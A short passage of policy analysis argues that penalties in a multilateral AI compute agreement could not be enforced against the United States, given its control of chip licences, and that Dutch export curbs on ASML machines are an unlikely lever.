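The penalty would not work against the United States, which controls the chip licences and has the most projects. If Washington exempted its own data centres from the common rules, or gave Abu Dhabi chips on easier terms than Canada, the other members would have no comparable penalty to impose. The Dutch government could restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but it seems very unlikely to do so over a skipped inspection in Texas.
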